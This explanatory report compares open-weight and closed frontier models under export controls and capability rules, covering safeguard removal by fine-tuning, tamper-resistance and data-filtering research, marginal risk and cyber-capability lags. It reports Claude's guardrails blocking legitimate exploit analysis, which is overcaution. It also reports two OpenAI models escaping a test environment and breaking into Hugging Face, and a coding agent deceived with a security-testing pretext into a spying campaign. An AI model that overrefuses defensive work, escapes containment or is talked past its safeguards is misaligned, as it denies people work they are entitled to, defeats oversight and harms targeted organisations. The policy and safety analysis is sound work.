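# Open-weight and closed frontier AI models under export controls and capability-based rules

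## How do open-weight and closed models differ, and what can a rule attach to?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. People use them to write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers keep closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, on servers they control and let customers use them over the internet. They post open-weight models, such as the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as files that anyone may download and run.

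Governments have two main legal tools for models they consider dangerous. Export controls restrict what may go abroad, and capability-based rules put duties on developers whose models are powerful enough. Both are easiest to apply when a company provides access to the model, as is always the case with closed models. An open-weight model may have one such company, dozens, or none.

### How a model comes to be a file

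A model of this type is a neural network made of layers of small calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. The first, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, and usually trains it to refuse harmful requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but someone who obtains the weights and the network's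 architecture has a working model without spending that money.

Two cheaper kinds of training matter for the law:

- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It costs a small part of the original sum, and it can teach a model to draft legal documents in a minority language or undo its refusals.
- Distillation trains one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). The Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model on reasoning produced by its R1 model, for a reported $10,000 or so. The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, so a closed model can serve as a teacher too.

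With hosted access, the customer sends a request to a server, which runs the model and returns only the answer, while the weights stay on the server. The host can also add other software around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model through a programming interface (an API) without giving them the weights.

### The range of openness

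Open and closed are the two ends of a range. Adapted slightly from Bengio and colleagues, with examples from 2026 where there are good ones, it runs like this:

- Fully closed: only the developer can use the model. Google's Flamingo is an older example.
- Hosted access: outsiders use the model through an app or an API. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra belong here.
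- Open weights: outsiders can download the model, run it and fine-tune it. Examples are Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Mistral Large 4 from France.
- Open weights with much of the rest: Nvidia releases a good part of the training data for its Nemotron models, though not all of it, as Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, points out.
- Open source in the full sense: weights, training data and code are all public. Lambert's examples include OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and EleutherAI's Pythia.

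Most models from the third step down are not open source, though journalists and companies often call them all that. In software, open source means that anyone can inspect, rebuild, change and redistribute the whole program under a licence with few conditions. Nobody can rebuild Kimi from its weights. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The licence can also fall short. According to *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026), Amazon published Ergo under its own terms, which are fairly generous but are not an open-source licence.

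The missing data and code hardly matter when judging how dangerous a model is. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that access to the weights is what lets someone repurpose a model, so regulators should care about the weights. The distinction between open-weight and open-source models can matter a lot when reading a statute, since a law that exempts "open source" models leaves room to argue over whether Kimi or Ergo qualifies.

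The open models on this list are not toys. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier, by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

### What each side values

People want open weights mostly so that they don't have to depend on somebody else's server. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines and keep its records on site. A drone can run a small model on board and avoid the delay of sending data to the cloud and back. Researchers can examine the internals of the model, which some work on interpretability (the study of how a network arrives at its output) requires. Amazon (2026) said it published Ergo's weights because customers wanted the control to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data.

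*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with Claude models, but Claude's guardrails blocked much of the work because they treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. The company then switched to a version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and got further. This is a single incident, reported in a commentary that argues against restricting open weights, but it shows that independence from a provider can be valuable in an emergency.

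Open models offer more independence, but in Mozilla's developer survey they reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure.

The case for closed models rests on what a host can do after release. It can decide who gets access, watch for abuse, correct a fault for every customer at once, and withdraw the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers give up these controls when they publish weights, and that publication cannot be reversed. This concession carries some weight because Z.ai, whose business is publishing open models, co-wrote the document with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Brookings also accepts that control over deployment gives closed providers a strong incentive to invest in guardrails and updates.

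### Export controls and capability-based rules

An export control requires people to get a government licence before sending goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign place or a foreign person. Weapons parts and advanced machinery are the classic cases. Giving technology to a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export. For AI, the weights are the obvious thing to license. Hosted access is harder to fit under an export licence, because a customer abroad can use the model while the weights stay at home.

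A licence system needs an exporter who knows where the goods are going and can be made to wait for approval. A company selling hosted access roughly fits because it has accounts, payments and some idea of where its customers are. A company that posts weights publicly is sending them abroad, but it can't give the regulator a list of recipients. In any case, American export regulations exclude technology already made public without restriction.

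Capability-based rules impose duties on a developer once its model can do something dangerous, such as give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. These duties might include running tests, reporting to an agency or publishing a safety plan. If the law defines the trigger by test results, it sets a capability threshold. But dangerous abilities are hard to test for, and testing has to wait until the model exists. Legislators have therefore often set a compute threshold, which uses the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training as a proxy for capability.

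A common rule of thumb puts the compute for pre-training at

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in use at each step and $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode, in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Each token of pre-training for a model of that shape costs about $6.2 \times 10^{11}$ operations. It would cross $10^{25}$, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, after roughly 16 trillion tokens.

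A compute threshold is appealing because a developer can work out the training compute before training starts. But training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and the latter adds nothing to the training total. Distillation weakens the link further, since a student model can acquire much of a teacher model's skill with very little compute of its own.

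### Five points where a rule can attach

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful example because it has been both closed and open-weight. Moonshot launched it only as a hosted service on 23 October 2026, then published the weights on 4 November. A rule could have attached to it at five points, and different people could be held responsible at each.

| Point | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer and its suppliers of computing power | The same, and later anyone who fine-tunes the published weights |
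| Testing before release | The developer | The developer |
| Publication of weights | No such step, barring theft or a leak | The developer and the site that carries the file |
| Hosting | The developer, or a cloud company working with it | Any company that offers the model; nobody but the user if the user runs it |
| Use | The user, whom the host can monitor and cut off | The user, often with no host in between |

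The first stage a rule can attach to is training. A law could require developers to filter out hacking data or report large training runs, and it would work equally well for open and closed models, because at this stage the developer normally has the only copy. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company also cut hacking data before it released the weights. But Moonshot had published K3's weights in July, so any company with enough chips could have trained K3 further and become a developer itself. Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who should answer for harm from a modified open model.

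At the second point, testing, the same party is responsible for both kinds of model, but problems found after release are harder to fix in open-weight models. If a tester finds a dangerous ability in a closed model a month after launch, the developer can add a filter or take the model down. Neither option works once a model's weights are public. Tse and colleagues conclude that the thresholds at which test results hold up a release should therefore be more conservative for open weights. The tests also have to cover more, since a model that refuses requests in the laboratory may behave quite differently after someone else fine-tunes it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as Özcan and colleagues describe it, also relies on safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is so hard. Moonshot's staggered launch gave it twelve days in which the public was using the model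 and the company could still have switched it off. A regulator could require a similar but longer window.

Only open models have a publication step that a rule can attach to. Such a rule could apply to Moonshot, which uploaded the weights, or to Hugging Face, which hosts them. Hugging Face can delete the file, which will deter casual users but won't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. China could have forbidden Moonshot to upload the weights, while the United States has more power over Hugging Face, which Brookings counts as a U.S. startup.

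Rules on hosting could work for the largest open-weight models, though probably not for small ones. Stored at one byte each, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most people will use the model through some company's data centre. That company can keep logs, check customers and refuse service just as Anthropic can. But there may be many such companies, in many countries, and the developer need not have a contract with any of them. TechNode reported that Huawei had announced support for running Kimi on its own Ascend hardware. Customers can use Amazon Ergo through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service or download it from Hugging Face, as Millward (2026) wrote in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. A duty on hosts would cover use through Bedrock but not people who download the model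 and run it at home.

The last place a rule can attach is the user. Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes whatever software the culprit used, so in principle the law reaches users of both kinds of model. In practice, a closed model's host can spot a suspicious pattern, close the account and hand its records to the police, but no host can do this when someone runs an open-weight model such as Kimi on private hardware. The developer can forbid certain uses in a licence, but the licence is effective only to the extent that the developer can detect breaches and act on them. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models were used in Chinese military work anyway.

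## What control is lost when weights are released?

A company that hosts its own model can control its use by more than a licence. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the host's controls in arguing that the most capable models should stay closed. The table adds identity checks to that list, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts among the ordinary tools of a hosted service.

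| Lever | Hosted access | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The host sees requests and can look for patterns of abuse | Requests never reach the developer |
| Identity checks | The host can ask who customers are before letting them in | Anyone can get the file from someone who already has it |
| Rate limits | The host caps how much each customer uses the model | The user's hardware sets the only limit |
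| Banning users | The host closes the account | No account exists |
| Updating safeguards | One change reaches every customer | Each user decides whether to install a new version |
| Investigation | The host can go back through its records | Any records belong to the user |
| Withdrawal | The host switches the model off | The copy keeps working |

The last column describes a copy that people run on their own machines, not one they rent from a cloud company.

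A developer can publish a host's filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off. Tse and colleagues still think the filters are worth publishing because they prevent accidents, deter unskilled users and give honest companies something to build on. A host can also label all the text or images a model produces as AI-generated, but anyone running a downloaded copy can leave the labels out.

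Researchers have looked for ways to regain some of the lost visibility. A developer can build an identifying mark into the weights, and statistical tests can suggest which published model a variant descends from. Casper and colleagues describe both as tools for studying how open models spread. These tools might help trace a modified model that turns up in public, but they can't provide any information about one kept on a private computer.

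Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can do it and post the result for ordinary users to download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face carries thousands of such variants. Hundreds appeared for gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. For the very largest models, Tse and colleagues expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since few others can run or fine-tune them.

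### Release goes one way

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't take them back afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have done little more than publish a corrected version and ask people to switch.

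This matters because people keep learning about a model after its release. They find faults, which companies that have built products on the model will have inherited. They also find ways to make it more capable. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning took a model well past its advertised abilities. The same weights that looked harmless when published may therefore turn out to be more useful to a criminal a year later.

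When tests leave real doubt about whether a model has a dangerous ability, there seems to be good reason to start with hosted access, because a developer can release the weights later but can't recall them once they are out. Waiting isn't always the better choice, since it deprives users of the open model in the meantime and achieves little if somebody else has already published an equivalent.

### Closed models fail too

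A closed model can be unsafe even with its host's controls in place. Its safeguards fail in at least four ways, some of which the developer can correct much better than others.

- **Jailbreaks** are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made progress against them but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. The host can't take back an answer it has already given. It can add a filter against the prompt, retrain the model and close the account.
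- **Fine-tuning services** let customers adapt a closed model on the host's servers. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training. The altered model never leaves the host, so the host can find it and shut it down.
- **Distillation** is harder to correct. A host that notices a customer collecting answers on a large scale can cut that customer off, but it has no technical hold on a student model that the customer has already trained.
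- **Theft** of the weights leaves the developer with almost nothing to do. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

If a closed model's weights are stolen, the developer loses much the same control as if it had released them, but the thief gets them instead of the public. Honest researchers still can't study them, and the thief has no reputation to protect. Anyone who relies on closed weights for safety therefore also relies on the developer's security.

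Open models can also make closed ones easier to attack. Bengio and colleagues note that someone may study published weights without being monitored by a host and find weaknesses that a similar closed model shares. The closed model's host can at least fix those weaknesses once it learns of them.

### Why further training undoes refusals

A model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, before its developer trains it to refuse. Refusal training changes what the model does with that knowledge but leaves most of it in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites Jain and colleagues' argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

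Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that safety training did. If a fairly small change to the weights produced the refusals, another can remove them, and the model needn't relearn any chemistry or programming. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakens refusals, so a company that adapts an open model for customer service may weaken its safeguards without noticing.

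In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how widespread this weakness is among 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and some innocent, and searched for the most damaging settings. They counted only results where the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some models lost most of their abilities along with their refusals, which would make them of little use to an attacker.

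The team scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing one). Under the worst tampering, every model scored above 0.74, and ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial, a model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 and one with 70 billion scored 0.93, so larger models were no more resistant in that range. The score measures how willing and convincing a model is, not whether someone could cause harm by following its advice.

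### Early attempts at tamper resistance

For several years researchers tried to build tamper resistance into finished models. One method, TAR (Tamirisa et al., 2024), simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the model until the simulated attacks are less effective. Another, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. "Unlearning" methods try to erase selected knowledge.

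Researchers measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Developers of new defences often reported that theirs withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues found that the best lasted only several hundred when other teams tried to break them. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods, which had made the knowledge hard to reach but had not removed it.

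Hossain and colleagues think part of the trouble was that each team chose its own attacks and its own measure of success. They ran the same tests on seven defences, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. TAR did a little better than most. A version published by its inventors lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before any attack, that model answered only about 18% of the general test correctly, compared with about 45% without TAR. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

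The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After careful tuning, one of them cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such methods may therefore help against careless damage or a half-hearted attacker, but they offer very little protection against someone willing to keep trying.

### Leaving the knowledge out

These methods all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Developers can instead remove that material from the training data, so that the model has no such knowledge for later fine-tuning to recover.

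In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from the full data. For the others, a program searched every document for suspicious terms and set aside those that contained two or more. In some runs, a small classifier then checked these documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

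The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that had been removed. The models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times what the earlier methods had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, did not restore the biology knowledge at all. The team saw no loss on tests of other subjects.

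These are the best published results on tamper resistance at that size, but the models were small, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights. The tested models could not hold a conversation or carry out tasks, and the team measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions about harmless topics close to weapons work. The team also notes that attacks like these only give a lower bound on what a better attacker could do.

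A later experiment by Rathi and Radford (2026), *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, supports the basic idea. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show real dangerous abilities. They compared removing individual tokens from the training data with removing whole documents. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their knowledge of neighbouring biology fell slightly.

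Rathi and Radford also tried to restore the medical knowledge by fine-tuning. With the largest models, this took up to 13 times as much text after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method. The effect at frontier scale is harder to predict. Filtering suppressed medical knowledge more strongly as the models grew, which is encouraging. But larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover it, as a share of their original training compute. That share fell for both filtered and unlearned models, though it fell faster for the unlearned ones.

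Filtering has not worked in every trial. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, cited by Casper and colleagues, found that one version had no useful effect on gpt-oss. The details of the filter may explain the difference, but developers publish so little about what they remove that outsiders can't easily tell. Filtering has also done poorly on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies such as willingness to help with harmful requests or toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when an ability depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents.

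### How much resistance is enough?

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the model's original training data. Someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more. Casper and colleagues say an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

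O'Brien and colleagues are more hopeful that attackers will struggle to find the right text. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 making the collection used in the attack and its test questions, and that collection was a fairly harmless substitute for the text a real attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. This is an informed guess, because nobody has measured how good the text would have to be.

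If it's right, filtering could stop a lone amateur but would only delay a state or a well-funded group. The protection also ends once someone posts a retrained model, because others can then use it without the money or expertise that retraining takes.

### How filtered knowledge comes back

A model can use information it never learned if the prompt includes it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave their models the research abstracts that contained the answers. The models trained on filtered data did well. Current models often work with search tools that fetch documents, so a user may not have to find the right page.

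Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped, because circuit breaking interfered with the models' use of the supplied documents. But all the defences failed when the team fine-tuned the models and then gave them the documents.

O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the dangerous material, a person can find it too, and the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact on a public page, but it is less reassuring for a long project in which someone has to judge which papers matter, reconcile them and work out what went wrong in the laboratory. Experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and a model that lacks the background may be at the same disadvantage as an outsider. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. The 1,000 questions can't settle it, since each came with a passage that made the answer easy.

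### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Writing about dangerous biology is fairly distinct from other writing. A filter that removes detailed work on making viruses more infectious from the training data will also remove some useful science, but the model can still write software, translate letters and explain how cells divide. O'Brien and colleagues removed fewer than one document in ten and found no loss outside biology.

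Hacking has no such boundary. An attacker has to read code, understand networks, spot errors and write programs that exploit them. Programmers do all of this daily, except perhaps writing exploits, and the people who defend systems write those too, to check whether a flaw is real. A filter could remove collections of finished attack programs, but removing debugging would ruin the model for the work that most customers want from it.

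Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive and defensive computer security. They are also unsure when models can develop dangerous abilities from innocuous data. We can therefore infer little from the biology experiments about what Moonshot achieved by cutting hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cut may make the model less practised at attacks, but a good programmer with a few examples could probably make up for much of that lack of practice, and a model may be able to as well.

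### How far could safeguards replace a host?

Filtering some biological knowledge out of the training data could replace part of the protection a host provides. A model that lacks the knowledge gives a novice less help even after somebody removes its refusals, which is a real improvement on earlier safeguards for open-weight models. No published method works nearly as well for hacking. In both areas, a safeguard inside the weights doesn't let the developer see who is misusing the model or correct a mistake. The developer also has to choose the filter before training, so it can't cover a danger that people recognise only after release.

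Hosting a filtered model gives the provider more control than releasing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive biology out of the weights and give trusted researchers a separate library of documents to use with the model. The provider could deny everyone else access to the library and later revoke the researchers' access. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the documents can supply them.

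Some newer proposals would keep part of this control after publication. Under one, the developer would train selected abilities into separate modules, which it could withhold when releasing the rest of the model. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have shown this only at small scale. Other proposals would encrypt parts of the model or tie it to approved chips, so it runs only with the developer's permission. Nobody has made these work for a frontier model either. Casper and colleagues observe that a model users can't run independently isn't open-weight in the usual sense.

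## How much danger does an open release add?

The danger of publishing a model's weights is its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A criminal who downloads a weak model gains little from it, even if they can remove its safeguards in minutes.

### How to estimate marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a method for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new open-weight model will help gangs that break into company networks and demand a ransom. It would work through these steps:

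1. Define the threat: who would attack whom, and how. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The same model might help an amateur a great deal and an intelligence service hardly at all.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the release. Ransom gangs already have tools, and attackers already misuse closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing security testing, and it carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations.
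3. Look at existing defences, such as software updates, strong passwords and backups. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, including unpatched systems and default passwords.
4. Estimate what the release adds. It might give the gangs more skill, cut their costs or let them work with no host watching.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition. A software company might fix flaws faster, while a hospital with old equipment might not be able to.
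6. State the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

Kapoor and colleagues compared earlier studies of misuse with this list and found that most had covered only some of the steps and so couldn't show how much risk open models added. They did find considerable marginal risk in one area, fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and the defences were poor.

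The amount of danger a release adds depends heavily on the baseline, and Zhang notes that evaluators often struggle to agree on one. Kimi K3 adds a lot compared with a search engine, but less compared with the best earlier open model. The comparison with closed models depends on the attacker. Someone who can reliably jailbreak Claude gains less from Kimi K3 than someone whose account Anthropic would close within a day.

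If a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months anyway, an open release mostly brings the risk forward by three months. That may still be serious if defenders need those months to fix their systems.

### Can small steps add up to a large risk?

Judging each release against the last one can miss a large cumulative increase in risk. If every new open model makes a serious attack 10% more likely than the one before did, no single developer adds much, but after ten releases an attack is about 2.6 times as likely as it was at the start. Each release also raises the baseline for the next, so the test never becomes harder to pass.

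A developer can reply that it controls only its own release. Once thousands of people have downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot can't undo that release by withholding Kimi. If Moonshot measured Kimi's added danger against a world with no open models, it would be counting the effects of Z.ai's decision as its own.

This seems right for one company making one decision. It's less convincing as a basis for policy, because a government can influence the whole series of releases. It could fix the baseline at the open models available on a certain date and ask how much risk all later models have added in total. Kapoor and colleagues' method allows this, since it already includes an estimate of existing risk, and anyone who repeats that estimate honestly will notice if it keeps rising.

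The reply is even weaker when a developer relies on what its rivals are about to do. If every company publishes because it expects the others to, their predictions can all be correct and their releases can together create a risk that none of them would have chosen.

### How far behind are open models?

Open models have usually trailed closed ones, so a typical release adds few abilities that no model had before, but it makes existing ones available without a host's controls. Defenders have the length of that delay to prepare. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 put the delay at less than a year, and most later measurements are shorter.

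Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model had reached 368 by then. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

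The lags Raschka gives for earlier releases follow no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. The method also leaves out models that the closed laboratories haven't released.

The research institute Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between open and closed models on its general index for the first part of 2026. General indexes may somewhat overstate the abilities of open models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test run by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

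Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models in its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The analysis used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each, and a long attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the long attack. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

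In October 2026 Epoch AI's researchers compared models on an index of hacking ability, and GLM-5.3 was then the leading open model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI published the newest official result on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI built three new simulated networks with stronger security measures, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

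| Measured by | When | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI | 8 December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's launch to the release of Kimi's weights |

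Open models can become much more capable even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. In spring 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. In July the institute didn't know whether open models would make similar jumps. By December it thought the lag was broadly unchanged, which means the best open model had made a similar jump about half a year after the closed models.

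Open models may also make attacks cheaper, and an attacker who can afford many more attempts may not need the best model. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network as the others. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

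### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the UK and US governments' AI institutes jointly ran two tests on Kimi K3 while it was still available only as a hosted service. They published the results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a faulty copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. The model scores points for each stage it reaches, the most serious being arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

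The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model a way into the network and ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
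| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two strongest |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the average of 76%. Kimi was clearly behind the closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the best open model. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average in the network. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

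The single complete attack is probably the most important result. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had directed it to and given it initial access. Four closed models had already completed the same attack, but Kimi K3 was the first model with this ability whose weights were about to be published.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and several features of it limit what one can conclude:

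- The simulated network had no staff or security software fighting back, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. A model that set off alarms lost nothing. A real company would usually be harder to attack.
- Moonshot's hosting arrangements meant that the institutes could run only some of their tests. Kimi's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the scores of other models.
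- Small differences on ExploitBench may mean little. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 about 21% earlier the same month, three points below its score in the joint assessment.
- The testers switched off the filters around the closed models to measure their full ability. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the comparison is therefore not with these models as customers normally get them.

A ransom gang can't normally use the version of a closed model that reaches step 28, because the public version has filters and its host can close the gang's account. The gang can, however, download Kimi K3 and use its full capabilities. Kimi K3 may therefore have added more to what criminals can do than the comparison with American models suggests. Fine-tuning could also make it better at attacks than the version the institutes tested.

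### Open models that came later

Four months after the Kimi K3 tests, researchers at Epoch AI showed that another open model, GLM-5.3, could attack a real browser, Firefox. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The victim only had to click once. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the model worked without human help, and Firefox has more than 200 million users.

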